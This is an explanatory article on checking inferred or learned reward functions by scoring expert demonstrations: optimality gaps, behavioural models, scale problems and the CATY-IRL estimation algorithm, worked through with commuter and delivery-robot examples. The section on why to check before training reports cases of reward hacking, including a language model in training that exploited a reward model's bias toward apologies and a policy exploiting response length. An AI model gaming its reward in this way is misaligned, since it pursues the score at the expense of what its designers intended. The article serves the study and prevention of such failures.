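# Testing a learned reward function against expert behaviour

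## What does it mean to infer a reward from behaviour, and why check the result?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state, action or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. For many tasks nobody can write a good reward function by hand, so engineers fit one to recordings of people doing the task or to people's judgements of how well a machine did it. The fitted function can have errors that stay hidden until an agent has trained on it. One way to test the function is to score the behaviour of an expert, meaning the person or system whose behaviour serves as evidence of what the designers want. If the function has captured the task, the expert's behaviour should score at or near the top. This kind of test can be described as "reward sanity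 checking", but it has no settled name in the field and no single inventor.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Take a commuter who can reach work by either of two train routes. The direct train takes 60 minutes. The other route takes 50 minutes if she makes her connection and 80 if she misses it, which happens one day in five. An MDP describes her situation with a set of states (where she is and what time it is), a set of actions (board this train, wait for that one), a distribution over starting states, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The definition in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) also includes a reward function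 $R$ and a discount rate $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes in each state, possibly at random. The return is the total reward over an episode, here one journey:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The expected return $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the average return over the journeys it produces. Suppose the reward is minus one point per minute and $\gamma$ is 1. The direct train then has an expected return of −60, and the route with a change has 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−80) = −56. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, so under this reward the commuter should change trains.

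Some papers define an optimal policy more strictly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) requires the policy to take only optimal actions in every state, including states it never reaches. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) requires only that the policy achieve the highest possible expected return. The weaker requirement suits a test on observed behaviour, since nobody has seen what the commuter would do on a platform where she has never stood.

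### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. The behaviour usually comes as demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. If the commuter takes the direct train every morning, a reward of −1 per minute does not make her choice optimal. Adding a 10-point penalty for changing trains does, because the route with a change then scores −66 against −60 for the direct train. Any other penalty above 4 points would also work, which illustrates the general difficulty that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

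The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour is older than the term "inverse reinforcement learning". In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed the problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. He gave a complete analysis for a narrow class of systems, with linear dynamics, a fixed linear control law, quadratic losses and a single control variable. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still lists "inverse optimal control" as a synonym. Stuart Russell raised the problem in machine learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng posed it for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing one from that set. Two of the algorithms require the expert's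 whole policy, while the third requires only a finite set of observed trajectories.

Inferring the reward can be more useful than copying the policy because the reward can still apply when the setting changes. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). For example, a list of which trains to board is useless in another city. If we know how many extra minutes a traveller would accept to avoid a change of trains, we can use that to plan a route there too. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) uses driving as an example of a task where it is hard to state exactly how to trade off one aim against another.

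Skalse and Abate point out that the standard for a good inferred reward depends on its use. An engineer who only wants a machine to imitate the expert needs a reward that helps with the imitation, even if it doesn't match the expert's real aims. But the match is essential for anyone who wants to know what the observed agent is trying to achieve. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this kind of inference to payment fraud, where the "expert" is the fraudster and the purpose is to understand the fraudster rather than imitate them. Auditing a reward also requires identifying the expert's real aims.

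### Three behavioural models

An IRL algorithm cannot infer a reward from behaviour alone. It also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert's reward relates to their actions. Most algorithms in the literature use one of three such models.

Ng and Russell assume **exact optimality**, meaning that the expert's policy is optimal under the expert's reward. Under this strict assumption, if the commuter takes the direct train even once, she cannot be maximising the minutes-only reward. The model does not allow for the possibility that she took it by mistake because she was half asleep.

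**Boltzmann rationality** allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The expert then picks $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable expert. Under the minutes-only reward the direct train is 4 points worse than the alternative, so the commuter takes it 40% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1 and less than 2% of the time if $\beta$ is 1. A single direct journey therefore proves little about a careless commuter. Ten in a row say a good deal more: with $\beta$ at 0.1 and independent choices, they are over a hundred times as likely under the reward with the 10-point penalty as under the minutes-only reward. Ramachandran and Amir built Bayesian IRL on this kind of reasoning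 in 2007, combining prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still refers to Boltzmann rationality as the standard model.

**Maximum causal entropy**, which Brian Ziebart introduced, treats the expert as maximising return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

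Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the policy's choice in a state, a measure of how random the choice is, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the model is attractive because it can treat a poor action as a random slip, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under it. For a single decision, the formula gives the same probabilities as Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. The two differ over a sequence of decisions, because the Boltzmann expert values each action as if all later choices will be perfect, while the entropy-maximising expert allows for randomness in its later choices. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a train journey, in which a person with limited attention may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route where one missed connection would cause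 a long delay. They acknowledge that the example fits the model only roughly. The bonus can also favour a route merely because it has more choices along the way.

The inferred reward depends on the chosen model of behaviour. If the commuter is exactly optimal, the penalty for changing trains must be at least 4 points, but under either noisy model a smaller penalty is possible, though less likely. Real people don't match any of the three models exactly. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically and respond to risk, whereas most IRL work assumes exponential discounting and indifference to risk.

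### Rewards learned from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to tune language models, draws on a different kind of data. People compare two outputs and mark the better one. A reward model, which is a neural network that scores another model's outputs, then learns to give the preferred output the higher score. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the training objective as maximising the average of

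$$\log \sigma\big(R(y^w) - R(y^l)\big)$$

where $y^w$ is the preferred output, $y^l$ is the rejected one, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in score into a probability. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring output. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with two options and $\beta$ equal to 1. So preference training has a behavioural model too, but it describes how a judge chooses between finished outputs. A behavioural model in IRL describes how an expert acts.

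A person can judge how well a task is done without being able to do it. In Alexander's example, it is easy to see whether a simulated figure is running properly, even though it is almost impossible to write down the control signals that would make it run. Demonstrations are easy to collect in some settings, since a car maker can record its customers' driving. But Gleave and Toyer note that demonstrations leave open what the reward should be in states the expert never visited. A researcher can ask for comparisons that cover those states, but they require more mental work from the person answering.

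Expert demonstrations give an auditor new evidence about a preference-based reward model if they weren't used to train it. A reward inferred from demonstrations will tend to favour those same demonstrations whatever its faults, so an auditor would want to test it on recordings that weren't used to fit it.

### Why check before training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the true utility $u$ of an output, which nobody observes, from the learned reward $\hat{r}$. Training selects a policy for its high $\hat{r}$. A close fit between $\hat{r}$ and the preference data does not show what happens to $u$ once the policy has been heavily optimised for $\hat{r}$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains how the two can diverge. The reward model is trained on a finite and imperfectly labelled sample, but it has to score outputs that change during training,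 and the policy can move towards a region where those scores are unreliable. Gaining high reward in ways that the reward's designers did not want is usually called reward hacking.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model in training kept exploiting this, and the training run collapsed. This is only one case, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a more general pattern, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises: optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a stronger one. They found this in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, where a system generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Rewards learned from demonstrations have the same weakness. In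 a study of length hacking, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) found an exploitable feature in its own demonstration-based reward and had to refit the reward during training to suppress the exploitation.

Training cautiously and stopping at the first sign of trouble limits the damage, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that easing off the optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) objects to a related habit, in which designers train a policy, watch it misbehave, and adjust the reward until the behaviour improves. The reward then depends on the quirks of one learning algorithm. The paper argues for judging a reward function independently of the algorithm that will later optimise it.

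### Two forms of the check

Knox and colleagues use "sanity check" broadly, for any quick test of a reward. They list eight, including checks for whether the reward omits an outcome people care about, counts the same outcome twice, or contains a loophole a policy could learn. When they applied the list to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of the reward functions failed the tests in the first three checks. At least 13 of the publications rewarded following rules of thumb about how to drive, such as not changing lanes, even though a car may need to change lanes to keep clear of an erratic pedestrian. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other framework for validating driving rewards, and criticized some of the eight checks as impractical to carry out by hand in such a complex domain.

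The test against an expert is narrower and comes in two forms. The direct form checks whether the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal under the candidate reward, meaning the reward function under test. Lazzati and colleagues treat a reward as more compatible with the demonstrations the closer the expert's expected return comes to the best possible. If the candidate is the minutes-only reward and the expert is the commuter on her direct train, her return is −60 and the best possible is −56, an optimality gap of 4 points. A behavioural model is needed only to decide how large a gap is too large. Comparing the expert's return with the best possible can also reveal that a reward is open to hacking. If a reward model gives too much reward for apologies, a grovelling policy would get a far higher return than any competent expert, so the test would show a large gap, provided that the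 search for the best policy found the grovelling one.

In the comparative form, an auditor runs IRL on the expert's demonstrations to obtain a second reward function, then compares it with the candidate. For the commuter, IRL might yield a reward with a sizeable penalty for changing trains where the candidate has none. The auditor then learns what the candidate lacks, as well as that something is wrong. This form relies more heavily on the behavioural model, since a wrong model can produce a wrong reward for comparison. *IR$^3$* (2026), which reconstructs a reward from the behaviour of a tuned language model and compares it with the original reward model, also warns that two rewards can match on average and still differ in the regions that most influence training. To check for this, it trains a new policy on the reconstructed reward and tests whether that policy reproduces the tuned model's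 behaviour.

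## How is a reward tested against an expert's behaviour?

The direct form of the test comes down to two numbers. Let $J^*(R)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can reach under a candidate reward $R$, and let $J^E(R)$ be the expected return of the expert's policy under the same reward. The optimality gap is the difference between them:

$$\text{gap}(R) = J^*(R) - J^E(R)$$

The gap is never negative, because the best return is the maximum over all policies, including the expert's. It is zero exactly when the expert's policy is optimal under that reward. The rewards with a gap of zero make up the feasible set, which Lazzati and colleagues treat as the full range of goals that an optimal expert might have.

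We assume for now that the auditor knows exactly how the environment works and what the expert does in it. In practice, an auditor has to estimate both from data, which adds errors.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a measure of error

Membership of the feasible set is all or nothing, so it can hide large differences between rewards. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of a diner who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and who eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another differs only in giving the muffin 0. Neither belongs to the feasible set, since the diner would do better with the cake under both. But the muffin falls short of the cake by only 0.01 under the first reward, and by 1 under the second. Lazzati and colleagues call this shortfall "(non)compatibility", because a larger number means a worse fit.

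A third candidate gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 0 and the soup 1. Its gap is also 0.01, even though it reverses the order of cake and soup. The reversal should not affect the gap, because the diner has shown that she likes muffins best but hasn't shown whether she would rather have cake or soup.

Most IRL algorithms take demonstrations and return a reward. Lazzati and colleagues instead treat IRL as a classification problem. Their algorithm takes a reward and a threshold $\Delta$, and returns "yes" if the gap is at most $\Delta$ and "no" otherwise. With $\Delta = 0$ it accepts only rewards in the feasible set, and with a higher threshold it accepts more. If the reward for each step lies between −1 and 1 and every episode has $H$ steps, the gap cannot exceed $2H$, so a threshold of $2H$ accepts every reward.

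*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) introduced this framework for a practical reason. The feasible set contains infinitely many rewards, so no program can list them all, but a program can check one reward at a time. An auditor who already has a candidate reward needs only that one check. The threshold also leaves the auditor some room for judgement, and Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli suggest using it to allow for noise in the demonstrations or for an expert who is slightly worse than optimal.

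### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points when it reaches its goal, and loses 1 point for each step and $w$ points for each wet tile it crosses. The short route takes 2 steps and crosses 1 wet tile. The long route takes 4 steps and crosses none. The expert, a person steering the robot by remote control, always takes the long route. The auditor wants to know which values of $w$ fit this behaviour.

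To find the best possible return, the auditor can work backwards from the goal. From the wet tile, the robot loses $w$ points for the tile and 1 for the remaining step before it collects 10, so the rest of the journey is worth $9 - w$. From the first dry tile, it has three steps left, so the rest is worth 7. Entering either route from the start loses another point, so the short route is worth $8 - w$ and the long route is worth 6.

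| Wet-tile cost $w$ | Short route | Long route (expert) | Best possible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Under a reward that ignores water, the expert's detour scores 2 points less than the best path. A 1-point penalty for the wet tile halves this gap, and a 3-point penalty removes it. In general, a penalty of $w$ leaves a gap of $2 - w$ until $w$ reaches 2, and no gap from there on, so within this family of rewards the feasible set is every $w$ of at least 2.

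Suppose the operator slips and takes the short route once in every hundred runs. Under $w = 3$ the expert's return drops from 6 to 5.99, which leaves a gap of 0.01. The exact test now rejects $w = 3$ and every other value except 2, because a policy that uses both routes can be optimal only if the two routes tie. A classifier with a threshold of 0.1 is much less sensitive to such slips, and accepts any $w$ from about 1.9 to 12. The slips also rule out very large penalties that a record without slips would have allowed.

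### Finding where the expert's action falls short

The gap summarises all of the expert's behaviour in one number. To repair a reward, an auditor also needs to find where it is wrong, and comparing actions one state at a time helps with that.

Ng and Russell's condition for exact optimality does this. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write it as

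$$(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}\,\mathbf{r} \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a \neq a^*$$

The terms are:

- $\mathbf{r}$ is the reward written as a list, with one number for each state.
- $a^*$ is the expert's action. The expert may do different things in different states, but relabelling the actions gives the expert's choice the same name everywhere.
- $P_{a^*}$ is a table of probabilities. Row $i$ gives the chance of moving from state $i$ to each other state when the robot takes the expert's action. $P_a$ is the same table for an alternative action $a$.
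- $\gamma$ is the discount rate and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged when it multiplies it.
- $\succeq 0$ means that every entry in the resulting list, one for each state, is at least zero.

Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the vector of state values, where a state's value is the expected return if the robot follows the expert from there. This value is the state's own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next, so $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma P_{a^*}\mathbf{v}$. Solving for $\mathbf{v}$ gives $(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}\mathbf{r}$, which is the right-hand part of the condition. The inverse matrix equals $I + \gamma P_{a^*} + \gamma^2 P_{a^*}^2 + \dots$, so its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the expected number of visits to state $j$ starting from state $i$, with later visits discounted. Multiplying by $\mathbf{r}$ adds up the rewards for all those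 visits.

The second step multiplies $\mathbf{v}$ by $P_{a^*} - P_a$. This compares where the expert's action leads with where the alternative leads, assuming the robot goes back to following the expert afterwards. The reward for the current state cancels because it is the same for both actions. If no single departure from the expert's policy improves on it in any state, no combination of departures does either, so the condition is enough to prove that the policy is optimal.

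The robot has a real choice only at the start. The expert's action leads to the first dry tile, worth 7, and the alternative leads to the wet tile, worth $9 - w$. The entry for the starting state is therefore $7 - (9 - w) = w - 2$, and the condition holds when $w$ is at least 2, as before. (The example has no discounting, so the inverse exists only if the auditor leaves out the "finished" state where the robot stays for ever. Every route ends, so this causes no trouble.)

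Once the auditor has the matrices, this check needs only multiplication, with no search for the best policy. For a grid of 16 by 16 squares with five actions, an example used by Zhu and colleagues, the condition comes to 256 × 4 = 1,024 inequalities. But the auditor has to know the expert's action in every state, including states the expert never visits. The condition also has useless solutions. A reward that is the same in every state always satisfies it, because each row of probabilities in both tables adds up to 1 and the difference cancels. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward that most favours the expert's actions over the next-best ones, with a penalty to keep most of the rewards at zero.

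A version based on $Q^*$, the expected return from taking an action and then acting optimally, asks less of the data. For each state that the expert visits, the auditor computes a loss:

$$\ell(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a^E)$$

where $a^E$ is the expert's action, or an average over the expert's actions if the expert chooses at random. As Lazzati and colleagues show, a reward belongs to the feasible set exactly when all of these losses are zero. When they are not all zero, their expected total over an undiscounted episode equals the gap. Each mistake counts once, in the state where the expert makes it, because $Q^*$ assumes that everything afterwards goes perfectly.

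Suppose the operator takes the long route and also stops for one step on the second dry tile. With $w = 0$, the expert's return is 5 and the best possible is 8, a gap of 3, of which 2 is lost at the start and 1 at the stop. With $w = 3$, the loss at the start disappears but the loss of 1 at the stop remains. Changing $w$ further will not remove it, so the auditor should look at that tile. Perhaps people cross the corridor there and the candidate reward has no term for bumping into them, or perhaps the operator made a mistake.

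### Scale and thresholds

A threshold of 0.1 means little until the auditor has fixed the scale of the rewards. If we divide the robot's $w = 0$ reward by 100, the robot receives 0.1 on arrival and loses 0.01 per step. Its preferences between routes stay the same, but the two routes now return 0.08 and 0.06, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.02. An auditor with a threshold of 0.1 would reject the original reward and accept the scaled copy. The copy would even appear to fit better than the $w = 1$ reward, which has a gap of 1 but at least penalises water.

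Lazzati and colleagues (2024) give the general rule that multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies its gap by the same number, while adding a constant to every step leaves the gap unchanged. The second part assumes that all episodes have the same length, but the robot's routes differ in length. If we add 1 point per step to the $w = 0$ reward, the bonus cancels the step cost, both routes return 10, and the gap falls to 0. To keep the gap at 2, the robot would have to keep collecting the bonus after it arrived, until a fixed finishing time.

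In the 2024 paper, Lazzati and colleagues also consider dividing the expert's return by the best possible return. For the $w = 0$ reward, this ratio is 6/8, or 0.75, and it stays the same if the reward is divided by 100. They define the ratio only for rewards that are never negative. The robot's step costs break that rule, but both returns are positive, so the calculation still works. However, adding a constant changes the ratio. If the robot gets 92 points on every run for being switched on, the returns become 98 and 100 and the ratio rises to 0.98, even though the bonus gives no reason to choose either route.

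No formula that uses only these two returns can avoid both problems. Subtracting 6 from returns of 8 and 6, then halving the results, gives 1 and 0. Any other pair of unequal returns can be shifted and rescaled to 1 and 0 in the same way, so a measure unaffected by shifting and rescaling would give the same answer for every such pair. The auditor could learn from it which return was larger, but not by how much.

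An auditor who wants a graded measure therefore has to compare the gap with another quantity. For example, the auditor can divide it by the largest single-step reward, or by the difference between the best return and the return of a reference policy, such as standing still for 10 steps for a return of −10. The table applies each measure to the $w = 0$ reward and to two altered copies of it.

| Measure | Original | Divided by 100 | With 92 points added to every run |
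|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Expert's return ÷ best return | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Gap ÷ largest single payment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.022 |
| Gap ÷ (best return − return for standing still) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Dividing by the largest reward or penalty corrects for scale, but one extreme value can dominate the result. A penalty of 1,000 for falling down a stairwell that neither route goes near would cut the normalised gap to 0.002. Requiring rewards to lie between −1 and 1, as Lazzati and colleagues do in their analysis, does not fix the scale, because a reward that meets this limit still meets it when divided by 100.

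The reference policy gives the steadiest results in the table, but the auditor has to choose it. If the idle robot stands still for 100 steps instead of 10, the value in the last row falls from 0.11 to 0.019, and almost any purposeful behaviour looks close to optimal. A reference that chooses between the two routes by coin toss gives a normalised gap of 2 for both $w = 0$ and $w = 1$, so the auditor can't tell that the second reward fits better. It seems sensible to choose the reference before looking at any candidates and to report the raw returns next to the normalised gap.

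A reviewer of the 2024 paper raised the scale problem as an objection, and Lazzati and colleagues replied that whether it matters depends on what the reward represents. In some cases the environment gives the agent a measurable reward, so the scale is fixed and "within 5 points of optimal" has a clear meaning. In other cases the reward is only a mathematical device for representing which trajectories someone prefers. Doubling it represents the same preferences, so a fixed tolerance has no clear meaning.

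Learned rewards are mostly of the second kind, but some have a usable unit. The commuter's reward was in minutes, and the robot's is in steps as long as every candidate reward subtracts 1 point per step. A reward model trained on comparisons also has a unit, because each difference in score corresponds to a definite probability that the higher-scoring option is preferred, at least until an engineer rescales the scores for training. A gap in units like these is easier to judge than an abstract ratio. The gap also depends on the length of the task. An expert who loses 0.02 points per step has a gap of 2 after 100 steps, so an auditor comparing tasks of different lengths should divide each gap by the number of steps.

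### Experts who are known to be imperfect

Sometimes the auditor knows that the expert falls short of the best possible return and has a rough idea by how much. Lazzati and colleagues cover this case by supposing that the expert's gap under the true reward lies in a known range $[L, U]$. The feasible set then contains the rewards whose gap falls inside the range, and the (non)compatibility of any other reward is its distance from the range:

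$$\overline{C}^{L,U}(R) = \begin{cases} L - \text{gap}(R) & \text{if } \text{gap}(R) < L \\ 0 & \text{if } L \le \text{gap}(R) \le U \\ \text{gap}(R) - U & \text{if } \text{gap}(R) > U \end{cases}$$

This is the ordinary gap when $L$ and $U$ are both zero. If only $L$ is zero, the expert is at most $U$ worse than optimal, a setting that Poiani and colleagues had studied before.

Suppose the robot's operator is a trainee, and the auditor believes they score between 0.5 and 1.5 points below the optimum per run. The $w = 1$ reward has a gap of 1, which is within this range. The $w = 0$ reward has a gap of 2, which is 0.5 too high. The $w = 3$ reward has a gap of 0, which is 0.5 too low, because it makes the trainee look better than the auditor believes they are. A lower limit $L$ above zero also rules out the constant rewards that pass the ordinary test. When every step of a fixed-length episode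 earns the same amount, all behaviour is optimal, so the gap is 0, which is below $L$.

The range is the weak point because it describes the expert's losses under the true reward, in that reward's units, and the auditor doesn't have the true reward. Scale also matters more here than in the ordinary test. Halving the $w = 0$ reward reduces its gap from 2 to 1, which is inside the trainee's range, so the reward now passes even though it still favours the same route. Any reward with a gap above zero can pass after a suitable rescaling (provided $U$ is above zero), so this variant is useful only when something outside the test fixes the unit.

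### Noisy experts

A noisy behavioural model already describes how the expert makes mistakes, but the ordinary gap doesn't allow for them. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert with a temperature of 1 chooses once between two actions with values 1 and 0. (The temperature is $1/\beta$ in the earlier formula, so a higher temperature means a noisier expert.) The expert picks the better action with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73.1% of the time. Their expected return is 0.731 and the best possible is 1, which leaves a gap of 0.269. This is the gap under the expert's true reward, so an auditor who rejects any reward with a gap above 0.1 would reject the correct one.

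Lazzati and colleagues note that their classification scheme extends to maximum-entropy and Bayesian IRL once there is a suitable measure of (non)compatibility. For an expert who maximises return plus an entropy bonus, the natural measure is to count the bonus on both sides of the gap:

$$\text{gap}_\alpha(R) = \max_\pi J_\alpha(\pi) - J_\alpha(\pi^E)$$

Here $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy, $\alpha$ is the temperature, and $J_\alpha$ is the expected return with the entropy bonus included. In the example, the expert's choice has an entropy of 0.582, so their total is 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313. The highest total any policy can reach in a single choice is $\alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$, where $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$. With these numbers that is $\log(e + 1)$, also 1.313, so the gap is zero.

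An expert who always picks the better action does worse by this measure. They collect 1 point and no bonus, so their gap is 0.313. This follows from the model, which assumes that the expert makes noisy choices at temperature 1. If such an expert still never takes the worse action, they probably see a difference of more than 1 point between the two actions, and the candidate reward understates that difference.

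The new gap measures how well the reward predicts the expert's choice frequencies. For a single decision, it equals $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the expert's actual probabilities and those the reward predicts. Over many decisions, the divergences in the states the expert visits add up, with later ones discounted. On longer tasks, where the two noisy models differ, the gap under the true reward is guaranteed to be zero only for the entropy-maximising expert, and a Boltzmann expert can have a small gap.

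Counting entropy also solves much of the scale problem, because the temperature sets a unit for the reward. If we divide the values 1 and 0 by 100 and keep the temperature at 1, the predicted frequency of the better action drops from 73.1% to 50.2%. An expert who picks that action 73.1% of the time then has a gap of 0.109, so the scaled-down reward no longer gets a nearly perfect score. An all-zero reward does no better, with a gap of 0.111. The auditor still needs a value for the temperature, and a wrong one distorts the result in the same way as a wrong scale.

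For the robot's original operator, who takes the long route every time, the three assumptions about the expert give quite different results:

| Wet-tile cost $w$ | Optimal expert: gap | Expert known to lose 0.5 to 1.5 points: distance from range | Noisy expert, temperature 1: gap with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

The first and last columns favour $w = 3$ and the middle one favours $w = 1$, although the behaviour is the same in all three. The gap in the last column keeps shrinking as the penalty grows, because a noisy operator is likely to avoid the short cut on every run only if the penalty is large. The gap falls to 0.0003 at $w = 10$ but never reaches zero. If the operator had taken the long route on 73.1% of runs, $w = 3$ would have fitted exactly.

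## How is the test run when everything must be estimated from data?

An auditor who has only data must estimate both parts of the gap. The expert's expected return is fairly simple to estimate from recordings. The best possible return is harder because it depends on where actions lead, including actions the expert never took.

### The CATY-IRL algorithm

In 2024 Lazzati and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this problem called CATY-IRL, in which CATY is short for "compatibility". It uses a fixed set of expert recordings, together with data that an agent gathers by exploring the environment or a simulator of it. There are five steps:

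1. The agent explores without any reward, to learn where each action leads. A good method for this "reward-free exploration" covers the environment so well that the auditor can later find a nearly optimal policy for any reward from the same data.
2. The auditor adds up the candidate reward along each expert trajectory and averages the totals. This gives an estimate of the expert's return, $\hat{J}^E(R)$.
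3. The auditor uses the exploration data to plan. Working backwards from the last step, they find the best return that any policy could reach, $\hat{J}^*(R)$.
4. The estimated gap is $\hat{J}^*(R) - \hat{J}^E(R)$.
5. The reward passes if the estimated gap is no larger than a threshold.

Suppose the candidate reward for the delivery robot in the previous section ignores water, and the auditor has 20 recordings of the operator. In 19 of them the robot takes the long route and scores 6. In the other it also stops for a step and scores 5, so the average is 5.95. During exploration the robot tries the short route 50 times, and on 10 tries it skids and loses a step. The short route is worth about 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.8, so the estimated gap is 7.8 − 5.95 = 1.85.

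Step 2 uses only the recordings, and step 3 uses only the exploration data. Lazzati and colleagues keep the two datasets separate to simplify their proofs. For the version without exploration, they note that pooling the data might work better in practice. After the exploration, the auditor can test further rewards without collecting more data. If the expert is known to be imperfect, step 4 also measures how far the estimated gap lies from the expected range, and the amount of data required stays the same.

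### Moving the threshold

The auditor chooses a maximum error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. Given enough data, CATY-IRL guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated gap is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The proof bounds the error in each half of the gap by $\varepsilon/2$, with a failure probability of at most $\delta/2$, then adds the errors and the failure probabilities.

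The test therefore gives the right verdict when a reward's true gap is more than $\varepsilon$ from the threshold, but it may not when the gap is closer. Suppose the auditor wants to accept gaps of up to 1.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.6$. The robot's $w = 1$ reward has a true gap of 1 and should pass, but its estimate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. The $w = 0$ reward has a true gap of 2 and should fail, but its estimate could be as low as 1.4.

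The auditor can choose which mistake to avoid by moving the threshold. If they lower it by $\varepsilon$, to 0.9, the $w = 0$ reward can no longer pass, but the $w = 1$ reward may fail. If they raise it by $\varepsilon$, to 2.1, the $w = 1$ reward is sure to pass, but the $w = 0$ reward may pass too. Writing $\Delta$ for the largest gap the auditor wants to accept:

| Threshold applied to the estimate | Rewards sure to pass | Rewards sure to fail |
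|---|---|---|
| $\Delta - \varepsilon$ | true gap at most $\Delta - 2\varepsilon$ | true gap above $\Delta$ |
| $\Delta + \varepsilon$ | true gap at most $\Delta$ | true gap above $\Delta + 2\varepsilon$ |

Both rows hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. The lower threshold makes sense for a final check before training, when accepting a bad reward would have serious consequences. The higher one suits a first pass through many candidates, when a closer check will follow.

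An auditor who wants to accept only rewards under which the expert is exactly optimal sets $\Delta = 0$, so the cautious threshold is $-\varepsilon$. A true gap is never negative, but an estimated gap can be if the expert was lucky in the recordings or the planner underestimated the best return. Even a reward with a true gap of zero would pass only if its estimated gap were too low by at least $\varepsilon$. A finite sample can hardly ever show that the gap is zero, only that it is probably small.

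### How many expert trajectories?

For a list of $|\mathcal{R}|$ candidate rewards and episodes of $H$ steps, Lazzati and colleagues show that the following number of expert trajectories is enough:

$$n \ge \frac{2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}$$

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much the average of independent samples is likely to differ from its expected value. With 10-step episodes, an error of 0.5, one candidate reward and a failure probability of 0.05, the fraction is 2 × 100 / 0.25 = 800 and the logarithm is ln 80, or about 4.382. Multiplying the two and rounding up shows that the auditor needs 3,506 trajectories.

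The number of trajectories required grows slowly with the number of candidate rewards, which appears inside the logarithm. Testing a hundred rewards takes 7,190 trajectories, about twice as many as testing one. Halving the error to 0.25 has a larger effect, quadrupling the number required.

The constant in the formula is right when an episode's return can vary over a range of width $H$, for example when each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Lazzati and colleagues allow rewards between −1 and 1, which doubles the width, so Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many trajectories, about 14,000 in the example.

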